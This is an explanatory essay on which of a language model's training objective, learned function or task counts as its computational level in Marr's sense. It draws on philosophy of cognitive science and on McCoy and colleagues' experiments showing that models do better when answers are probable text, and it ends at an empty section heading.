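# What a language model computes and why: training objective, learned function or task as its computational level

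## Marr's three levels and how a language model is made

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to translate letters, fix software and answer questions. Yet the first stage of the models' training consists only of predicting the next piece of a document, trillions of times. This makes it hard to say what a model computes and why. Researchers usually discuss this question in terms that come from the study of vision. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing system, whether a brain or a machine, requires explaining it at three levels, and that the most abstract level matters most.

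### The cash register

Marr's teaching example is a supermarket cash register. It performs addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. One can describe this mapping without mentioning any machinery. The order and grouping of the numbers do not affect the result, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has a negative that cancels it. These properties hold whether one writes the numbers in Arabic numerals, Roman numerals or binary.

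That is only half of the explanation, because it leaves open why the register adds the prices instead of, for instance, multiplying them. Marr's answer is that addition fits what shoppers consider fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the bill, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Someone who buys an item and then returns it for a refund should have spent nothing. Each rule corresponds to a property of addition, and Marr takes it as a theorem that together they define addition. Addition is therefore the appropriate thing for a cash register to compute.

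The what and the why together make up the computational level. The next level down, representation and algorithm, covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it follows. A register might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The lowest level, implementation, is the physical material that carries out the steps. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's transistors, and Marr mentions a tic-tac-toe machine that two programmers built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing one is not enough to determine the others.

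Marr put the computational level first because the problem a system has to solve shapes its computations more than the hardware does. He compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. The shape of a wing makes sense once one knows some aerodynamics.

The cash register is an easy case, though. Its builders intended it to add, the mapping it carries out is addition, and its job at the till is adding up prices. Nobody needs to ask which of these facts fixes the computational level, since the operation is addition in all three. Even here, readers differ over the purpose of the shopping rules. Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, presents them as conditions a system must meet to add reliably, whereas Marr used them to explain why addition is the right operation. The three facts do not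 coincide for a language model, and seeing how they differ requires knowing how developers make the model.

### From text to a finished model

A language model is made from text, which software first cuts into tokens. These are short strings of characters that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives an example in which one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. The pieces look odd because the scheme is based on frequency, not meaning. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) works through a toy case with the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is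 then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". Applied to large collections of text, the same procedure yields a vocabulary of the order of ten thousand tokens.

The tokens go into a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic operations. How it behaves depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. Given a sequence of tokens, the network returns one probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. In symbols, if θ stands for all the weights, the network computes

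p(next token | tokens so far; θ).

The model uses the same weights, θ, for sequences of every length up to a fixed limit. Training changes θ. Once training stops and θ is fixed, the formula describes one mapping from token sequences to next-token probabilities, which is called the learned function.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers gather a large body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models according to Baptista and colleagues, and run the network over it. At each position, the training software compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next. It computes a loss, a number that is small when the network gave that token a high probability, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the next token. The training objective is the quantity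 that training is designed to improve, here the loss on next-token prediction. The result of pretraining is a base model. Up to this point, the network has only assigned probabilities to existing text and need not have generated any.

To generate text, software uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the input, and runs the network again on the longer sequence, repeating until the text is complete. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop. The software can pick the most probable token every time, or draw at random so that likelier tokens come up more often. This rule is not part of the weights, so one learned function can produce different text under different rules. A base model also doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

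Post-training deals with this. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of texts in which a good response follows a request. The loss formula can stay the same, so the model is still learning to predict the next token in these texts. Reinforcement learning differs more from pretraining. The model generates whole responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. In the version that uses human feedback, people judge sample responses, and a reward function learned from their judgements scores new ones. This version usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to how it was before this stage. Developers also use further training to make models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

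The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that since January 2025, improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. Describing a current assistant simply as a next-token predictor leaves out much of how it was made.

### One request, three descriptions

Suppose a user types "convert 328 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit" and the model prints the correct answer, 622.4. The rule is to multiply by 9/5 and add 32. We can describe what happened in at least three ways.

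One explanation is that the model continued the text in a likely way. Documents in which someone asks for a conversion usually go on to give the converted figure, so pretraining shaped the weights to give such continuations a high probability. Instruction tuning then trained the model on many more texts in which a helpful answer follows a request.

Another description is that the network repeatedly received a sequence of token numbers and returned a list of probabilities, with no mention of documents or degrees. Suppose the tokenizer splits the answer into "622", "." and "4", and the network assigns them probabilities of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.95, each conditional on the preceding tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product, about 0.84. If the software always picks the most probable token, and these are the most probable, the user sees 622.4 every time. If it samples in proportion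 to the probabilities, about one run in six gives a different output, though the learned function is the same in both cases.

The user would give a third description: the model converted a temperature. That is a task, meaning a job with its own standard of correctness. The standard here comes from the definitions of the two scales and doesn't depend on what people have written about them on the web.

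Each description suggests a different answer to Marr's question. On the objective view, the computational level is the training objective. The system predicts text (or, after reinforcement learning, earns reward) because training selected its weights for doing so. On the function view, the computational level is the learned function, meaning whatever mapping the finished weights compute, whether or not the developers intended it. On the task view, the computational level is the jobs the model does for its users, so the account of this exchange is the conversion formula and the reasons it is correct.

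The training objective, the learned function and the task could each plausibly count as the computational level. The training objective readily explains why the model is the way it is. The learned function is the most exact description of what the model does, but a mapping with billions of parameters doesn't explain why the model does it. The task is the closest match to the cash register example, since what is computed is simple and the reason for computing it is obvious, but a language model has too many tasks to list, while a cash register has only one.

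The choice of computational level changes what counts as an error. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the source of the figure 328, McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4, a leading model of that year, to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32. It correctly answered 622.4. When they asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. On the task view, this is simply bad arithmetic. The objective view also offers an explanation. The first formula is common in internet text because it converts temperatures, while the second has no special use, so pretraining trained the network far more strongly to get the first one right. On this view, a pure text predictor fails when it gives too little probability to what people actually write, so if people often write a wrong answer, a perfect predictor will often produce it. On the function view, 457.6 is just the output for that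 input, and calling it wrong requires a standard from outside the function.

The choice of computational level also changes what we can say the system aims at. The same authors recommend regarding a model that solves a mathematics problem as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". On that view, the system aims at prediction, and solving the problem is the user's aim. A defender of the task view would say that the model aims at the right answer, at least in the thin sense in which a thermostat aims at a certain temperature. The learned function alone gives no grounds for attributing an aim unless something inside the network functions as a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explaining behaviour by attributing a goal, as the task view does, from finding an internal state that encodes the goal and guides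 what the system does next.

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to language models disagree about what belongs at the top level, the computational one. *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the training objective there. Much about these systems is opaque, but people wrote the objective down, so an analyst can start from the one thing that is well understood and reason towards the behaviour. The paper also counts as computational-level work some tests of whether a model's probability judgements are coherent, for instance whether the probabilities it gives to an event and to its opposite sum to 1. Next-token prediction does not obviously require such coherence. The models' departures from it resemble people's, and people wrote most of the training text. The tests use a standard that comes from the task of judging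 probabilities, so they are closer to the task view.

Keller and Eisenmann are more doubtful about the objective. They observe that people tend to assume they know what problem a model is solving because developers specify its objective, yet models show many capabilities that nobody managed to predict from the objective, the data and the architecture. This is a fair warning, but it does not refute the objective view. A theory can be correct even if people can't predict everything it explains, just as someone who knew all of aerodynamics might still fail to predict the hummingbird.

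*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), which concerns human thought as well as artificial networks, uses the levels differently. It argues that a system of explicit symbols and rules can be the correct computational-level account of a problem even when the underlying mechanism works more like a neural network and only approximates the rules. By the same reasoning, "multiply by 9/5 and add 32" could be the right account of what a language model computes when it converts a temperature, even if no step inside the network performs that multiplication exactly.

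## What a computational-level account must contain

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to language models disagree partly because philosophers disagree about what the top, computational level is. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, point out that Marr left impressive theories of particular visual tasks but no systematic account of this level. Philosophers have filled the gap in incompatible ways. Someone who thinks the level specifies a task will lean towards a different candidate for language models than someone who thinks it specifies a mathematical function.

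### What the retina computes

Much of the argument is about one example. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, sets three things side by side: a formula, a piece of retina that he believed roughly carries it out, and a silicon chip that does the same job. At the most general level of description, he holds, the three are alike. The formula is

∇²G * I

and it helps to find the places in an image where brightness changes suddenly.

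I is the image, a grid of numbers giving the brightness at each point. G is a two-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve. The asterisk stands for convolution. Convolution with G replaces each brightness value with a weighted average of the values around it, which blurs the image and removes details much smaller than the width of the bell. ∇², the Laplacian, adds the horizontal and vertical second derivatives, which measure how fast the rate of change is itself changing in each direction.

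A single row of an image shows why a second derivative is useful. Suppose the brightness values after blurring are 10, 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20, 20. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, 0, and the differences between those are 0, 2, 4, −4, −2, 0. The last list changes from positive to negative where brightness rises fastest, between 12 and 18. Marr calls such a point a zero-crossing.

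Marr had a reason for each part of the filter. Gaussian blurring is the kind least likely to introduce changes that were not in the original image. The Laplacian works the same way in every direction, so there is no need to measure the image separately at each orientation. Brightness changes over many distances, from the width of a hair to that of a soft shadow, so Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of edge detection*, proposed detecting changes separately at each scale, using filters of different widths.

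All this describes what is computed, and at this point Marr says that we have "no right to call these edges". The word "edge" suggests a physical boundary, such as the rim of a cup, and so far the theory contains only arithmetic on brightness values. To justify the word, a theorist needs facts about the world. Brightness in an image changes with the lighting, with how much light surfaces reflect, and with their distance and orientation. These causes are mostly local, since the visible world consists of creases, scratches, contours and shadows, and hardly ever of ripples that spread over a whole area and add together. A single cause should therefore produce zero-crossings at the same place in filters of neighbouring widths. Marr turns this into a rule, the spatial coincidence assumption, which treats zero-crossings that agree in position and orientation across a range of filters as the sign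 of one physical cause.

Nobody could derive that rule from the formula, because a retina could compute the same function in a world made of overlapping ripples, where its zero-crossings would be a poor guide to anything. Even in our world, the rule supports only the conclusion that there is one physical cause, which may be a shadow rather than the border of an object.

### A task, a function or a sketch

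On what Shagrir and Bechtel call the standard reading, a computational-level account describes a task by what its inputs and outputs represent. For example, early vision turns representations of light intensity into representations of physical edges. An algorithmic-level account explains how it does so. The standard reading suits the task view of language models, because "translates French into English" is the same kind of description.

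Shagrir and Bechtel agree that finding out what job a system does can take a lot of research, but they object that researchers could often describe a system's job before they had any computational theory of it. For example, physiologists recording from single cells already knew that some cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented lines. If naming the job were enough, Marr's top level would have added little to what the physiologists knew.

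The philosopher Frances Egan puts the mathematics at the centre instead. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan (2017) describes a strategy in which a researcher makes sense of a system's inputs and outputs by showing that it computes a function mathematicians already understand. The description holds in any environment, including those where computing the function would not help an animal to see. What the system's states represent is secondary. In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, Egan (2018) treats talk of "representing an edge" as a gloss, an informal commentary that connects the mathematics to the ability the researcher wanted to explain. This favours the function view, but mathematicians did not already understand the function a language model learns, so identifying it brings less of the insight that Egan values.

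Shagrir and Bechtel object that Egan neglects the why. The objection fits her early papers better than her later ones. By 2018 her full theory of a cognitive ability had five parts: the function, the algorithms, the structures they work on, the processes that operate on those structures, and an "ecological component", which is very close to Marr's why. This component consists of facts about the normal environment, such as the fact that sharp changes in brightness usually mark physical boundaries when they coincide at different scales.

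The role of content, meaning what internal states represent, remains in dispute. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, holds that an internal state is accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss, which researchers choose to suit their purposes. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* counters that content is part of the theory, because a landmark study of face recognition sorts brain states by their content. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, adds that content helps determine which function a system computes.

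Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver (2011) judge an explanation by how much it reveals of a system's causal structure. They treat the computational level as a sketch of a mechanism. Zednik explains in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* that such a sketch describes some features of the mechanism correctly and leaves gaps for later research to fill. For a language model, this reading would favour the learned function as an outline that researchers complete by finding the working parts inside the network. The training objective would matter only if training had left something in the network that corresponds to it, because a finished model no longer computes its loss.

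Egan replies that Marr's filter helps to explain how animals detect edges, even though its quantities need not correspond to any particular components of the brain. Shagrir and Bechtel think the sketch reading is mistaken because the top level relates a mechanism to its surroundings, while algorithms and hardware both concern the inside of the mechanism. Zednik sees less conflict, since people who study mechanisms also look at the environment to find out what a mechanism does. This is sensible advice about research, but the two views still differ. A mechanist counts the missing parts as a gap in the explanation, whereas Marr thought that one or two levels could be enough to explain some phenomena.

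### How the why might work

In Shagrir and Bechtel's reading, why a system computes something is as important as what it computes. Their main example is stereo vision. The two eyes see a scene from slightly different positions, and the brain has to work out which spot in the left image matches which spot in the right. With four spots in each image, there are 16 possible pairs, of which four are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the brain computes a pairing in which each spot has at most one partner and the displacement between partners varies smoothly almost everywhere.

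This pairing works because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and because matter holds together in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth. The two images alone don't show that the pairing is right. If the world consisted of spiky objects, the displacement would change abruptly nearly everywhere, and we would have no reason to expect the same computation to find the correct pairs.

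Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on Computational-Level Theories*, makes the stronger claim that a function is appropriate when the relations between a system's internal states are similar to the relations between the things those states represent. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, illustrate this with a brainstem network that helps to control the eyes. It converts signals for eye velocity into signals for eye position by integrating, or adding up, velocity over time. If the eyes turn at 20 degrees per second for a tenth of a second, they move 2 degrees, and the network must change its position signal to match. The network needs to integrate rather than, say, multiply because the eye's position is itself the integral of its velocity. Similarly, zero-crossings computed in the visual system mirror sharp changes in the light that objects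 reflect, which often fall along the objects' boundaries. Bechtel and Shagrir accept that such matches are always approximate.

Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, doubts that mirroring is the right relation. Marr's filter misses rounded edges, where brightness changes gradually, and responds to glare where there is no edge. Rumana also argues that Shagrir and Bechtel confuse a task with one of its solutions. The task is to mark the physical edges in a scene, and the filter is one way of doing it. The filter is also a compromise, since Marr chose the Laplacian partly to save computation. Computer vision now tends to use other methods, such as the Canny edge detector. If the task were to compute Marr's formula, the Canny detector would not count as a way of doing it.

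The retina is also an awkward test case, because Marr inferred the task partly from the cells' behaviour and then inferred their wiring partly from the task. Rumana prefers the barn owl as a test case. In the experiments, an owl in the dark hears a loudspeaker and turns its head. The experimenters decide in advance that the response is correct if the owl's line of gaze meets the speaker. Sound reaches the nearer ear first, and the angle to the speaker in degrees is roughly 0.38 times the delay in microseconds, minus 0.54. A delay of 100 microseconds therefore means an angle of about 37 degrees. Owls usually get within one or two degrees.

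Rumana explains this success through constraints. Some apply to anything that does the task. Even a crude device with two microphones and a motor has to detect the difference in arrival times and convert it into a turn. Others are specific to the owl. Rumana suggests, admittedly speculatively, that the owl's brain has to fit the information into a small cluster of neurons on its way to the muscles, so that it does not interfere with other demands on them. A mechanism suits a task when its features satisfy both kinds of constraint and so make better-than-chance success possible, whether or not its internal states resemble the outside world.

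The distinction between a task and its solution seems right, and it applies to language models. On the objective view, the task is to predict text, and the network solves it partly by being able to translate. The task view treats translation as the task and prediction as the means. Rumana's account creates a problem for anyone who wants to keep Marr's levels separate, because it relies on facts about clusters of neurons, which belong below the top level. Rumana accepts this and calls the result "task-fitting explanation" instead of computational theory.

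### Five tests for a candidate

Marr's examples and the disputes over them suggest five tests for any proposed computational level of a language model, though Marr himself left no checklist.

A candidate account should state a definite mapping from inputs to outputs. "The retina finds edges" does not specify the retina's output for a given image, while the formula gives a value at every point. Describing a chat assistant as giving "helpful answers" has the same weakness.

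The account should then explain why the mapping is appropriate, using facts beyond the mapping itself. Marr hoped to show that a computation is optimal in some sense or guaranteed to work. Shagrir and Bechtel require less, accepting a rule of thumb if it relies on a real regularity in the system's surroundings.

A computational-level account must also allow for error. Marr describes how a housefly's visual system steers it to intercept another fly a few inches away. Sometimes the fly wastes energy chasing a falling leaf, or an elephant in the distance. Its visual system is working normally, so we can call the chase a mistake only by a standard other than the fly's own input-output behaviour. The same is true of a retina that computes its function perfectly on a patch of glare. For Egan, the standard depends on the gloss. A frog that snaps at a metal pellet has made a mistake if researchers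 interpret its internal state as "fly", but not if they interpret it as "small dark moving thing". Bechtel and Shagrir draw a related contrast between Marr's theories, which describe the function a system actually computes, and Bayesian models, which describe the function it should compute. Bayesian models work out how a rational agent should update its beliefs on new evidence, and assume that the real system comes close.

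Fourth, the account should not commit to a particular algorithm. Marr and Poggio devised two algorithms for stereo vision. Experiments on human perception counted against the first and supported the second, but Marr and Poggio's theory of what the brain computes, and why, stayed the same.

Finally, an account should support predictions about new cases. Marr complained that early artificial intelligence researchers mistook programs for theories, so they often had to run a program to find out whether it could handle a case. The filter formula lets us predict the output for untried images, and the physical facts behind it help us predict where that output will be misleading.

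The readings differ over which of these tests a candidate has to pass:

| Test | Standard reading | Egan | Piccinini and Craver | Shagrir and Bechtel | Rumana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite mapping | Only in terms of what is represented | Yes, mathematical | A partial one will do | Yes, mathematical | Not required |
| Why it is appropriate | Not required | Yes, from facts about the environment | Useful for research | Yes, from fit with the environment | Yes, from constraints |
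| Room for error | Yes | Only relative to a gloss | Not a central demand | Yes | Yes, from the task's own standard |
| Algorithm left open | Yes | Yes, when stating the function | No, a gap to fill | Yes | Not entirely |
| Predictions about new cases | Loose ones | Yes | Not enough without causal structure | Yes, including where it will fail | Whether success is possible |

Someone who rejects one of the tests may rank the candidates differently. If error is only a matter of gloss, the learned function's lack of a standard of correctness doesn't count against it. A mechanist will not object to an account that specifies steps inside the network. Anyone who agrees with Rumana that a task needs no formula will find the task view easier to defend, because translating a letter well, unlike converting temperatures, has no formula.

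## The training objective as the answer

Next-token prediction has a formula, because the developers needed one to train the model. Anyone who thinks the training objective is the computational level can therefore say exactly what problem the model was trained on, derive predictions from it and check them.

### What the loss measures

At each position in a text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 1, the loss is 0. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The unit is called the nat. For a whole body of text, as in the standard definition that *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out, the loss is a sum over every position in every document:

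loss(θ) = − Σ log p(token | tokens before it; θ)

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the weights that minimise this loss also make the whole body of text most probable. Training a model to predict the next token is therefore the same as training it to assign high probability to whole documents.

Even an ideal model would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that 70% of texts that begin "I wrote a" continue with "letter" and 30% with "book", and that a model gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its average loss is

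−0.7 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.632 nats.

A model that gave the true probabilities would have an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.611 nats.

This second figure is the entropy of the continuation, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and no model can do better on average. The remaining 0.02 or so comes from the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. In general, if p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's,

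average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where H(p) is the entropy and D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training can reduce only this part, since the entropy doesn't depend on the weights.

The ideal solution to the objective is therefore to match the frequencies of the possible next tokens, not just to name the most likely one. A model that gave "letter" a probability of 0.99 and "book" 0.01 would have the same best guess as the ideal model, but its average loss would be about 1.39 nats, more than twice the ideal model's. On the objective view, the system computes, or is trained to approximate, the probability of each possible next token given any preceding text.

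Most long stretches of text occur only once in the training data, so a network that memorised the data would have the lowest possible loss on them. It would give a probability of nearly 1 to whichever token followed, instead of the "true probabilities". Developers would regard such a network as a failure, so the problem has to be predicting new text from the same sources. The formula does not specify which new text counts.

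### The argument for the objective view

McCoy and colleagues call their method the teleological approach, which means predicting a system's behaviour from the problem it was shaped to solve. Put as an argument for the objective view, it runs like this:

1. The problem that shaped an information-processing system is a good guide to what the system does.
2. That problem depends on the system's goal, the environment in which it pursues the goal, and the limits on its computation.
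3. For a language model, these are the training task (next-token prediction), the training distribution (internet text) and the architecture (a type of neural network called a transformer).
4. Training made the network good at this problem, so the finished model approximates a solution to it.
5. The model applies that solution to every request, including requests that seem to have nothing to do with predicting text.
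6. So the right account of what the model computes, and why, is that it predicts internet text with the means available to a neural network.

Most of the support for the first premise comes from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcrackers hide thousands of seeds and retrieve them months later, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that depends much less on hidden food. Someone who knew only how the birds feed could have predicted the difference.

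The second premise comes from the psychologist John Anderson (1990). It makes the view more plausible than its name suggests, because the training objective alone explains little. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so only the difference in training text can explain why the baseball model is no help with whisking an egg. Architecture fits less easily into the view, because Marr kept facts about machinery below the top level. Anderson's limits on computation bring some of those facts back into the top level, as the barn owl's small cluster of neurons did in Rumana's account.

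Premise four is partly a conjecture. McCoy and colleagues knew that the models they tested had also been instruction-tuned, but they analysed only next-token prediction, reasoning that pretraining takes much longer and so probably shapes a model more.

The surprising predictions come from the fifth premise. When a structure that evolved for one purpose takes on another, it can keep traces of the old purpose that the new one doesn't explain. The human spine descends from the spines of four-legged animals, which helps explain why people, who walk upright, get back pain. McCoy and colleagues looked for similar traces in language models and called them "embers of autoregression" (autoregression is another name for next-token prediction).

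They don't go quite as far as the conclusion above. They place their analysis at Marr's computational level, but they call the approach a useful lens and expect that it won't explain some properties of language models.

### Why a likely answer should win

The main prediction is that a model will do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in a task where probability should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule. A model that continues a text in the likeliest way looks for the output with the highest probability given the input. By Bayes' rule,

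P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input).

The input is the same for all candidate outputs, so their ranking depends only on the product P(input | output) × P(output). The prior, P(output), is how probable the output is as text, without considering the input. The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well the output fits the input.

A shift cipher shows how the prior and the likelihood interact. The cipher rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. "Chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose an enciphered message says that some people's names were chanted for security reasons. Only one English sentence fits the cipher text, so a perfect decoder gives "chanted" a likelihood of 1 and "changed" a likelihood of 0. The prior then has no effect, because anything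 multiplied by 0 is 0.

Now suppose the model's grasp of the cipher is slightly noisy. It gives the enciphered message a likelihood of 0.9 under "chanted" and 0.02 under "changed". Names are changed for security reasons far more often than they are chanted, so let the sentence with "changed" be 100 times as probable as English text. The two products are

- chanted: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- changed: 0.02 × 100 = 2

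The wrong answer gets about 69% of the two answers' combined probability. If better knowledge of the cipher cut the 0.02 to 0.005, the second product would be 0.5 and the right answer would get about 64%. The numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake when given the message, writing "changed".

McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system that solves this problem imperfectly should behave as if it stored a prior and a likelihood and multiplied them. The derivation doesn't require the network to actually do this.

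A perfect text predictor would decode the message correctly, provided that texts containing such ciphers usually give the correct decoding. The training objective therefore explains why the model's errors tend towards likely text, but we need limited training examples or a limited architecture to explain why it errs at all.

The noise should make rare tasks harder than common ones of equal complexity, because the network was trained on fewer examples of them. It should also make improbable inputs harder, but less reliably, because neural networks can often handle new inputs to a familiar task.

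### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding ciphers, reversing lists of words, counting, sorting, forming acronyms and giving public figures' birthdays. For most of the tasks, a simple procedure works equally well whatever the words are. For example, a person who can decode a cipher by moving each letter back 13 places can do so whether the sentence is ordinary or absurd.

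The researchers made three sets of sentences to vary the probability of the answer. The high-probability set contained 100 sentences from the news service Global Voices, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the medium set, a smaller language model replaced some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the low-probability set, the researchers shuffled the medium sentences but kept the first and last words in place, giving "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

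GPT-4 decoded rot-13 correctly 51% of the time when the answer came from the high-probability set and 13% when it came from the low-probability set. Other tasks showed gaps in the same direction, though of very different sizes:

| GPT-4's task in 2023 | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Shuffled words: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence: 97% | Shuffled words: 53% |
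| Swap each article with the word before it | Ordinary sentence: 83% | Shuffled words: 2% |
| Form an acronym from first letters | Common word: 76% | Rare word: 67% |
| Count the letters in a list | Answer is 30: 97% | Answer is 29: 17% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Put English into a play language | Pig Latin: 39% | An invented variant: 13% |

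The first five rows vary the answer, and the last three vary the task. In the article-swapping test, the input is nearly as improbable as the output, so the test doesn't fully separate their effects. Further tests pointed to the output.

GPT-4 scored 82% on ciphers with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but 2% with a shift of two. The difficulty of the arithmetic would not predict this gap. Shifts of one, three and 13 are the most common in web text, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others. GPT-4 was also much better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, and alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in a large sample of web text. Numerical sorting served as a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending.

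The models' errors also fit the analysis. When the researchers changed one word in an ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, both models gave the plausible word more often than the correct one, for example turning "otters" into "others". When GPT-4 was almost unable to decode a message, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. Given a message about a university professor in a cipher with a shift of ten, it wrote the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. If the likelihood is nearly the same for every output, the answer depends almost entirely on the prior.

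The theory's predictions were less accurate elsewhere. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three, possibly because its training data differed from the sample. The effects of improbable inputs were mostly small, as predicted, but in two of the counting tests they ran slightly opposite to the predicted direction. The effect was large for birthdays because they can't be worked out from a name. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the most-mentioned people and 23% of the least-mentioned.

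*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer made a significant difference in nearly every test. Claude 3 could decode some of the rare ciphers, so it seems to have learned a more general method, but its accuracy still rose sharply at a shift of 13. GPT-4 scored higher on the ciphers when asked to work step by step, but it still did better with common shifts and likely sentences.

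### Whether the effect persists in newer models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. If next-token prediction caused the earlier errors, a different kind of training might have removed them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that it had reduced them. On ciphers, o1 scored 92% for the most likely sentences and 47% for the least likely. Both scores are much better than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is still wide.

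At first, o1 showed almost no difference between common and rare tasks. It correctly formed acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time. With scores this close to perfect, a difference may not show, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. With less likely sentences, it did better at rot-13 than at a shift of 12. It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones.

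This appears to be the latest direct repetition of the experiments, and o1 is now an old model. Later research is less directly relevant. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares OpenAI's o4-mini, a later reasoning model, with GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. o4-mini was much better, especially at Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training text than shift ciphers. That suggests that training for reasoning makes performance depend less on how familiar the task is. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at easy but tedious puzzles once these became long enough. A long puzzle is not necessarily an improbable one, so those failures are not evidence for or against the prediction.

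In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tested for the prior directly. They gave three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and asked which of 26 possible shifts had produced each one. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased decoder would give all 26 the same probability. All three models clearly favoured some shifts over others, and the pattern differed between models. This fits the Bayesian analysis, in which the prior determines the answer when there is no evidence. It also shows why an explanation based on the objective needs the other two factors, since models trained to predict text can have quite different priors.

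So the effect persisted in a weaker form in the first generation of reasoning models, and small recent models still have the kind of prior that would produce it. It is unclear whether the effect persists in the strongest models of late 2026. They would probably get nearly everything right on the original tasks, so a fair test would need to use harder examples or count reasoning tokens, as with o1.

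Improvements like these do not contradict McCoy and colleagues, who predicted that some tasks would be harder than others, not that any would be impossible. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the same objective, arguing that next-token prediction prevents a model from connecting a procedure with its execution because it treats an explanation of how to multiply and the question "what is 23 × 17" as unrelated pieces of text. This does not follow. The objective may provide no special mechanism for making the connection, but the loss depends only on the probabilities a network produces, and a network that used the explained procedure to get the answer would have a lower loss on the answer than one that guessed.

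### The loss is absent when the model runs

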